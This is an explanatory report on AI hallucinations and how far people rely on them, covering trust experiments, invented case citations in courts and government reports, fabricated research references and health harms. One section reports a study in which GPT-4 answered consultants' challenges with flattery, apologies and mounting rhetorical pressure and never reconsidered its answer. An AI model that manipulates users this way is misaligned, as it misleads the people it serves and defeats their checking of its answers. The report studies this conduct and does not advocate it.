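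In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognised hallucinations. Just over half of the usable comments described impressions, such as an answer that seemed illogical or too general. The rest described some kind of checking, but in almost a third of those comments, the student checked by questioning the same model again.

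### How often people follow wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind tends to be wrong. In the first experiment, some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even after errors.

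Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment with 359 participants in which people who consulted a chatbot followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Their own judgement therefore reduced how often they followed wrong advice by only about 13 percentage points. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

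People can accept AI outputs without checking them even when they are not rushed. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the study's second experiment, in which half of 485 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle. A correct chatbot offset some of the harm from rushing, while a faulty one reduced accuracy with or without the time limit.

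*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent among people who could consult it.

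The third experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 on average and got 28 per cent of the questions right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with access to AI rated theirs at 76 and got 10 per cent right. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, rather than just using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

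Financial incentives helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and their share of right answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. They declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, still far below the 41 per cent among people with the same incentive and no AI. In another experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search results. With no money at stake, refusals to answer fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

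These experiments show what people do with bad advice but don't measure how often they get it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much. Their participants also had little to lose.

### Good records and missing feedback

People can learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible. Depending on the student, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and students learned the correct answers afterwards. In the fifth, it argued against whatever answer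 the student had originally given.

The first experiment used the results of 123 students, who had read that the model advising them might not always be correct. When the model had given four correct answers, it persuaded 95 per cent of students in the fifth conversation. It persuaded 80 per cent after a mixed record and 61 per cent after four errors in a row. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance, because Jones and colleagues picked a final question on which each student was unsure. When a model with a perfect record argued for a false answer, 96 per cent accepted it, though only 24 students were in that position.

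In later experiments without feedback, a good record gave the model no advantage. A consistently wrong model persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and a consistently right one 38 per cent. Real users often get no feedback either. Someone who asks about a diet or a career may wait years for the result and even then not know whether the advice caused it. In another experiment, people accepted the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent.

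Jones and colleagues treat the rates in their first experiment as an upper estimate of what models can achieve in favourable conditions. GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot does not have.

### Warnings, sources and expressed doubt

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, such a notice did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, likewise found that consultants it had warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output. A general warning is hard to act on because it applies to every answer, including the correct ones. A user who took it seriously would have to check everything and would lose most of the time the chatbot saved.

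Expressing doubt about a particular answer has more effect. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, summarises earlier work in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure". It also cites evidence that sources help people reject wrong answers, whereas explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. However, a source helps only if it is real, and nearly a quarter of the students' comments about hallucination problems in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey concerned wrong or invented sources.

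### Questioning the chatbot

Some users who doubt an answer ask the chatbot to justify it. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 BCG consultants in which the chatbot responded to such challenges with more persuasion instead of reconsidering its answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that 72 consultants, presumably a subset of the 244, tried to validate the output. The consultants were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and the researchers examined 4,339 prompts.

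When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4's reply typically added statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and advise people to check facts outside the chat.

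Downes, commenting on the study, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may have no correct answer. The second objection matters because a model is not at fault for defending a sound recommendation. The study is therefore stronger evidence that questioning a chatbot is a poor way to check its answers than that persuasion led the consultants to worse decisions. Some students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey described models that stuck to a wrong answer, while others described models that gave in to a student's wrong solution. So users can learn little about who is right from whether a model stands by its answer or changes it.

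### Whether experts do better

Expertise should help, since experts can recognise some errors on sight. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support this only indirectly, because the relevant findings are about confidence rather than expertise, and confident people can be wrong. In the first experiment, students were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their original answers. Across all four experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident.

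General ability helps somewhat. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking, or who score well on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, resisted faulty advice more often, while those who trusted AI more followed such advice more often. Professional experience did not protect the BCG consultants, and those who used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond its abilities at the time performed 23 per cent worse than those who worked without it. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so even experts are often novices on the questions they ask.

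People still need skill to use a good model well. In a medical study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, members of the public used leading models to identify a condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

### Four modes of chatbot work

How much checking is sensible depends on the task. Hannigan and colleagues sort chatbot work into four modes by how much the accuracy of a response matters and how easily the user can verify it. For each mode, they name the risk they expect to be most acute.

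| Mode | Does accuracy matter? | Is it easy to check? | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | Not much | No | Generating ideas | Ignorance |
| Authenticated | Yes | No | Planning a large investment in a new industry | Miscalibration |
| Automated | Yes | Yes | Pre-approving bank loans | Routinization |
| Autonomous | Not much | Yes | Answering routine customer enquiries | Black boxing |

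Ignorance means overlooking what is useful or harmful in the output. Miscalibration means trusting the chatbot too much or too little, and the suggested remedy is to keep a record of how often it is right. Routinization means the person in charge stops paying attention, and Hannigan and colleagues suggest occasionally doing some of the work by hand to stay alert. Black boxing means users don't understand how the system works and so don't know its limits.

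The grid doesn't specify whose interests decide what matters. A wrong answer to a routine enquiry may be trivial to a company but expensive for a customer who misses a refund deadline because of it. The bridge inspection and the citations in a legal brief both belong in the automated mode, since accuracy is crucial and a person can look them up, but people still skip these checks.

### The arithmetic of checking

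Suppose that a chatbot gets 2 per cent of legal citations wrong, and a lawyer uses it for a brief with 30 citations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

or about 45 per cent. A rate that sounds low for a single citation makes a false one nearly as likely as not in the whole brief. If errors tend to occur together, fewer briefs contain any, but those that do contain more of them.

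A check is worth making when

error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of the check

If 2 per cent of citations are false, each false one would cost £10,000 in penalties and lost work, and a check catches 90 per cent of errors, then checking one citation saves 0.02 × £10,000 × 0.9 = £180 on average. The check might cost £20 of the lawyer's time. Checking saves money as long as more than about one citation in 450 is false. It also saves money if the loss is £10,000 for the whole brief, however many citations are false. For a brief with 30 citations, the checks would cost £600 and reduce the expected loss from about £4,550 to about £580.

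The lawyer may still skip the check, because each check costs her £20 and will probably find nothing. At a 2 per cent error rate, 49 out of 50 citations are correct. She probably doesn't know the error rate, and may assume from experience that it is zero. Shortly before a deadline, 20 minutes of her time may also be worth far more than usual.

She may not bear the whole loss, either. If her client or someone else would pay £9,500 of the £10,000, the check is worth only 0.02 × £500 × 0.9 = £9 to her, which is less than it costs, although it is still worth £180 to everyone combined. With these numbers, a person who bears less than a ninth of the loss has no financial reason to check. This is common, since most of the incidents that Li and colleagues analysed harmed people who had not used the system. Users have more reason to check if they must answer for mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues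 cite earlier research in which people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids.

Better models can also lead people to check less. Research on automation has found that people scrutinise a system less as they come to trust it, and Hannigan and colleagues warn that supervisors may "fall asleep at the wheel". If the model's error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, but the share of errors the lawyer catches falls from 90 to 40 per cent, then the share of citations that are false and get past her rises from 0.2 per cent (0.02 × 0.1) to 0.3 per cent (0.005 × 0.6). The brief is less reliable even though the model makes a quarter as many errors. These figures are only an illustration, and a smaller lapse in attention would leave the brief more reliable than before. But the work gets the full benefit of a better model only if people keep checking as carefully as they did.

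### The cost of too much distrust

Users can also miss true information by trusting AI too little. Jones and colleagues cite older research in which people sometimes trusted computers less than they should have. In their own first experiment, about a quarter of students kept a wrong answer in the final conversation despite the model's arguments for the right one. Hannigan and colleagues describe managers who overlook accurate information because it came from a chatbot.

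In Shaw and Nave's experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy on puzzles by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Access would therefore raise average accuracy on those puzzles as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Good current models are right more often than that on many kinds of question, so someone who avoids them altogether may make more mistakes than someone who believes them too readily. Which habit is worse also depends on how much harm the mistakes do, since a wrong drug dose can do harm that far outweighs the time saved by a right one.

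Making people more suspicious in general does not necessarily help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Such people may reject more true answers and still believe the false ones. In another study, users who were told where a particular system tended to fail got better at spotting its errors and judging when to rely on it, across three kinds of task.

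## False outputs in court filings, official reports and research papers

Some lawyers skip the £20 check. When judges discover that a cited case does not exist, they usually set out how the citation reached them, who noticed the error and who had to pay. False references get into official reports and research papers in much the same way, but those cases leave less detailed records.

### An invented housing case

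Frederick Ayinde asked the High Court in London to review Haringey council's failure to house him while it reconsidered whether he had a priority need. His barrister drafted and signed written grounds that cited *El Gendi v Camden*, a 2020 High Court decision that does not exist. According to the grounds, the court had held that refusing to house someone in that position was a breach of statutory duty. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court judgment about the lawyers' conduct, gives an almost complete history of the citation.

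Nobody has established where the *El Gendi* citation came from or what prompt, if any, produced it. The barrister denied using AI for legal research, though she later said she might have taken account of AI-written summaries in search results without realising what they were. Mr Justice Ritchie, the first judge to examine the matter, said he could not tell whether she had used AI. The two judges who took it up next saw only two possibilities: she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

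A court filing cited a case that did not exist. The citation had a plausible name, a year and a genuine reference number, but the number belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. Four other cases cited in the filing did not exist either, and several people could have discovered this.

| Who could have checked | How | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The barrister | Look up the case in the National Archives' free database of judgments | She signed grounds that contained it |
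| Her supervisors | Read her drafts, since she was still in training | She said that nobody checked her written work; her chambers disputed that it had supervised her poorly |
| The law centre that instructed her | Ask for copies of the cases before filing | It did not routinely check barristers' citations |
| Anyone on Ayinde's side | Open the Housing Act, under which a council "may" provide the accommodation | The grounds stated that the council had to provide it |
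| The council's solicitor | Search for the cases | He reported on 4 February 2025 that he could not find five of them |
| The law centre, after this warning | Withdraw the citations | It sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" |

Only the council, the opposing party, caught the false citation, and it did so after the filing. It had a reason to check because it stood to lose if the citation went unchallenged. People on the side that filed it could assume that somebody else had checked, and the law centre's staff said it had not occurred to them that a barrister would rely on cases that don't exist.

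In April 2025 Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. In June the two later judges found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was extremely junior and there were open questions about her training. They referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

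The false citations mainly harmed the council, whose lawyers spent time searching for cases that did not exist, and the court, which held two hearings about them. Ayinde had accommodation by the first hearing, so there is no sign that the citations left him without a home. The public also paid for the defective work, because legal aid funded his lawyers.

The same judgment covers a second case, in which the source of the false citations is clearer. Hamad Al-Haroun, who was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company, did his own legal research with public AI tools, legal search engines and other websites. He said he had complete confidence in the results, and his solicitor relied on them in a witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the other cases did not contain the words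 quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for.

One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge handling the application. The High Court took this as a sign that the solicitor did not know the material was false, since a deliberate attempt to deceive her in this way was bound to fail. The case is a clear example of reliance, because the client and the solicitor both believed the output and passed it on.

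### An invented precedent in a decision to prosecute

A false citation can be more dangerous when the person relying on it has official power. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In April 2026 one of its senior prosecutors reviewed the case of a boy, now 14, whom police had arrested over an alleged offence when he was 11. She decided that the prosecution should continue. Her written record referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. Six days later, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision.

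According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, 13 days before the High Court was due to hear the boy's challenge. His lawyers found that the case the prosecutor had cited did not exist. She replied that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords case from 2009. The boy's lawyers argued that *R v JTB* did not contain the propositions she had attributed to the nonexistent case.

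The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that it did not affect the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes their reasoning. The boy's barrister accepted that the real question was whether any of the principles in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, and that several of them were uncontroversial. The judges rejected her criticisms of the rest.

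On those findings, the invented case did not cause the boy's prosecution, but his lawyers still had to search for the case and apply to amend his challenge four days before the hearing. The error also harms the public, which has to trust that the state prosecutes children on the basis of real law. The evidence that AI was responsible is weaker than the evidence that the case was false. The judgment does not mention AI. The CPS attributed the error to internet research, and the *Guardian* understood that the source was an AI summary in search results.

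The CPS had already admitted to a failure of this kind in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that the CPS's written submissions contained two fake cases. The fake cases came to light before the hearing, and the judge said they had no effect on the argument or the judgment.

### A court order based on cases that do not exist

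In the US state of Georgia, invented cases appeared in a judge's order. The Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) concerns a divorce that a husband obtained in July 2022 after serving notice by publication, a method meant for people whose whereabouts are unknown. His wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. In response, the husband's lawyer cited two cases that do not exist. The trial court denied her request in an order that relied on the same two cases and that the lawyer appears to have drafted.

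American judges often sign orders that one side's lawyer has prepared. This saves time but removes a check, because a judge who agrees with the result can sign without writing anything about the cases the order cites.

When the wife appealed, she pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. The lawyer's reply brief did not address this. Of its 15 citations, 11 were to cases that were fictitious or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request that the wife pay the costs of responding to her own appeal.

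The original hearing had no transcript, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The two fictitious cases were enough to overcome that presumption. The appeal judges cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed.

The wife had to appeal before she could get a proper decision on whether she had been wrongly shut out of her divorce. The husband lost a ruling in his favour that real authorities might have supported.

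The appeal judges suspected AI use but made no finding about it. They noted that 73 per cent of the brief's citations were bad, and that this was consistent with research in which language models hallucinated at least 75 per cent of the time. The comparison is weak evidence of AI use because the researchers had asked models about courts' core rulings rather than to supply citations, and had used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all outdated by 2025.

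### Does a false citation matter if the law is right?

Several people caught citing invented cases have defended themselves by saying the law they stated was correct anyway. The barrister in Ayinde's case compared the situation to a mislabelled tin that contains the right product. A struck-off solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases in an appeal made a similar argument, and the judge threw the appeal out as an abuse of the court's process.

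There is some truth in the argument. The judges in the CPS case looked at the substance, found nothing wrong with it and let the decision stand. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such cases, similarly said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers lose their credibility but still win because they were right on the merits.

But a citation also lets a reader check whether the law is right. In Ayinde's case, the grounds misstated the Housing Act as well as inventing cases. In Georgia, the appeal judges could not review the trial court's reasoning at all. Removing an obvious fabrication may leave the bad law in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, a corrected brief dropped its false quotation marks but kept its false descriptions of the cases.

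Fake citations cause some harms even when the filing states the law correctly. Kevin Castel, the New York judge in the 2023 ChatGPT case that Magnus cites, listed several. Opponents spend time and money exposing the fakes, courts put off other work, and clients may lose the benefit of arguments based on real precedents. The judges falsely said to have written the opinions may also be harmed. Another US court, quoted in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, called verifying citations an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

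Castel also feared that somebody might one day defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt that it was real, a legal version of the liar's dividend. A British tax tribunal faced a mild form of this in 2023. A taxpayer had submitted nine invented decisions. When the tribunal told her it could not find them, she asked how it could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal had full copies of those cases, which were also on public websites.

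### How many cases there are

The most widely cited count is Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, as well as some in which AI use was only alleged. When Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared in late December 2025, the database held about 712 decisions, about 90 per cent of them issued that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States.

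The October figures come from Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded the American entries and analysed them. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries have risen steeply:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. A partly overlapping group of 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of just over $110,000. These sums include awards of legal fees as well as fines.

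Most entries do not identify the AI tool. Of the 117 that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but some 30 to 40 mention products sold specifically to lawyers. These products usually use retrieval, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of leading legal research tools at 17 to 33 per cent. Those rates are too old to describe the tools on sale in late 2026, but they help explain why a lawyer who had paid for a specialist product could still appear in the database.

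The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom. He announced its hundredth entry on 28 October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). He had known of two or three cases in February 2025, and put the total at 76 in early September 2026 in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026). People and companies without lawyers account for 64 per cent of the hundred cases, lawyers or law firms account for 18 per cent, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer, account for 24 per cent, more than any other type of court or tribunal.

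Lee's hundred entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and Lee warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with AI problems. The count includes misuse other than false outputs, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot on a victim's statement. In one of the 25, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

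#### What the counts miss

All these counts leave out false citations that nobody noticed, and many that were noticed but not publicly recorded. An opponent may point out a fake privately, or the case may settle. Many lower courts never publish their decisions. The barrister in Ayinde's case had also cited non-existent cases in a county court, where the judge wrote to her head of chambers and then accepted assurances from both of them. That incident is on the public record because the barrister told the High Court about it.

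Distorted citations are probably under-represented as well. In a British tax appeal in 2025, a man used AI to help write his arguments, and the document cited genuine cases that did not support them. Searching for each case name would have found a real judgment, so somebody had to read the judgments to catch the error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, makes the related point that an opponent has no reason to report arguments that subtly damage the client's own case.

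More seriously, the counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. If AI-assisted filings become five times as common and the share with a false citation halves, the number of bad filings still rises to two and a half times its earlier level. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fakes, and decisions appear months after the filings they concern, so some 2026 entries reflect the models of 2025. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. The rising totals show that the problem remains, but models could still be making far fewer mistakes per citation than they used to.

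### Reports that governments commissioned

The opposing side in a court case has a reason to look up the sources cited in a filing. Most documents lack this safeguard. A commissioned report, for example, usually goes to a client who wants to use it.

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. Deloitte had reviewed the rules and software that automatically penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he had found up to 20 errors, including references to research that does not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal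 Court judgment.

Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report, in which it disclosed that its staff had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. If the recommendations had depended on the missing sources, they needed new support as well as new footnotes. Otherwise, citing those sources had only made the original report look better researched than it was.

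The department was the direct victim, since it had paid for research that was partly fictitious. Jobseekers could also have suffered if officials had changed the penalty system based on a false account of the law, though there is no evidence that this happened. Rudge caught the errors because he happened to know the supposed author's work, whereas the Haringey solicitor's search did not depend on that kind of luck.

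A local news site, *The Independent*, found references to non-existent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had prepared for the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. In the same year, the broadcaster CBC found at least 15 false references in a long-term plan for the province's schools. One was to a film called *Schoolyard Games*, a made-up example in a university's guide to citing sources. Nobody has established whether a language model or a person copied it into the plan.

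### Fabricated references in research

Researchers have measured false references in two ways: by asking a model for references and checking them, and by checking the references in finished papers. The share that are false is far smaller in finished papers, because authors discard or correct many bad references before anyone else sees them.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in a study of citation fabrication in mental health research. They had GPT-4o write short literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and looked up all 176 references. About 20 per cent were to works that do not exist. Of the references to real works, about 45 per cent contained errors, such as a wrong date or identifier. The model invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression, a heavily studied condition, but 28 per cent on binge eating disorder and 29 per cent on body dysmorphic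 disorder. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess more where their training text contains less information. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model with web search would probably do much better.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 finished papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the main conferences on machine learning. In January 2026 it reported 100 fabricated references in 51 of them, or about one paper in a hundred. If each paper had 50 references, about one reference in 2,400 would be fabricated. Specialists, many of whom study language models, had peer-reviewed all of these papers.

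The company has a commercial interest in finding such errors, although it is easier to confirm that a paper doesn't exist than that AI wrote a text. Its figure is a minimum because it counts only the references the company was prepared to call fabricated. The organisers of NeurIPS responded that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is fair for the experiments, but readers depend more on the references when they want to know whether an idea is new or whether earlier work supports a method. Peer reviewers read to judge the argument and rarely open every source, so most of the checking falls to the authors, who may have taken the reference from a chatbot to avoid that work.

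### How false references spread

A false reference does more harm once other people copy it. Courts have documented this in detail within single disputes. In Georgia, a judge's order repeated two invented cases from a lawyer's filing. In Al-Haroun's case, the solicitor repeated the false citations from his client's research in a witness statement. Each new document made the material look better established, although nobody had added any evidence.

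Unrelated publications were copying the same false references before chatbots existed. In *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017), the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing traced the origin of a non-existent article on scientific writing that nearly 400 papers had cited. It was a sample reference in a publisher's formatting instructions, and many authors had apparently left it in their papers by mistake.

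Search engines can make a fabricated reference look real. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, builds some of its entries from the reference lists of other papers, and marks them as citations when it has no copy of the work. A fabricated article can therefore get its own entry, with a count of the papers that cite it. A careful author who looks up the title may take the entry as confirmation that the article exists.

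The law has a version of this problem. Genuine judgments now discuss cases that do not exist, and publishers of legal databases have had to choose how to represent them, as UNC Law Library explains. When solicitors for Ayinde's barrister searched the internet for the five cases she had cited, they found them mentioned only in Ritchie's judgment and in news reports about it, which make clear that the cases are fake. A search tool that picked up the names without that warning could present the cases as real again, but this is a prediction, and the judgment records no instance of it.

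There is better evidence that models learn other kinds of published error. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that has appeared in a number of published articles, to the scanning of two papers from the 1950s, in which software seems to have joined words from neighbouring columns, and to a likely mistranslation from Persian. GPT-3 and some later models supplied the phrase when given passages from the original papers to continue, but older models did not. The models that supplied it had learned the error and could pass it on to new authors.

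It is still uncertain whether fabricated references will follow the same route on a large scale. Developers filter their training data, and a reference that appears in one obscure paper may have little effect on a model. A reference repeated in dozens of papers is more worrying, because a model that had learned it would give it every time. Asking twice would not expose the error, and a search engine might well return the same reference.

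## False outputs about health and about named people

Most of the people who relied on invented references lost money, time or credibility. A false output about health can injure the user, and one about a named person can damage the reputation of someone who has never used the system.

### From a health question to an action

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by an American health policy organisation, found that 32 per cent of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. A wrong answer injures someone only if they act on it, or put off acting because of it, before anyone corrects it.

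Doctors often have a chance to correct a false answer about health. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which more than half used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. But 27 per cent of recent users did not want to pay for a visit, and 14 per cent could not. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* adds that about 42 per cent of those who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional. Many of them probably didn't need to, since someone with a blister, for example, can usually treat it without a doctor. But no professional had a chance to correct any wrong answers they received.

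### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. A blood test showed far too much chloride, but bromide can falsely raise the reading. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay.

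Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to try removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The man's doctors did not see his conversation, so the advice he received is unknown. He remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, which his doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, one of two versions he might have used, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, though the same model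 can answer differently in another conversation.

If the man got a similar answer, it may have contained no false statement. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and an answer that says so but leaves out the danger of eating it is distorted rather than false. He had the idea of giving up chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, and a web search might have led him to the same product, but a doctor or pharmacist would very likely have asked what he wanted it for.

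Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that, when asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, which warn against using its products for diagnosis or treatment or relying on them as the only source of information. Those terms leave users to check the outputs themselves, though users may not realise they need to.

### What models know and what their users learn

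A single case cannot show how often chatbots mislead people about their health. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms. For each scenario, participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

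| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | More often than people using the models | About as often as people using the models |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people using their usual sources as for people using a chatbot.

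The transcripts show that participants often told the models too little and struggled to pick out the right suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with over 90 per cent when the models received the whole scenario. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

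Some of the advice was also dangerous. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were imagining an illness, so they had less reason than real patients to be careful, but also less reason to panic. Bean and colleagues collected the data in autumn 2024, and current models are much stronger. The results are still relevant because the models tested could already produce most of the right answers, and people still did badly with them. Patients simulated by another language model did better than the human participants, so a developer who tested only with simulations would have missed much of the problem.

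A chatbot can get more information from users by asking them for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who described their own symptoms. Four versions of the chatbot asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going for several turns before suggesting a diagnosis. On average, they were about 28 per cent more accurate than a fifth version that let the user lead. Across 517 cases, the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the right one more often than lists by clinicians who had read the same conversations.

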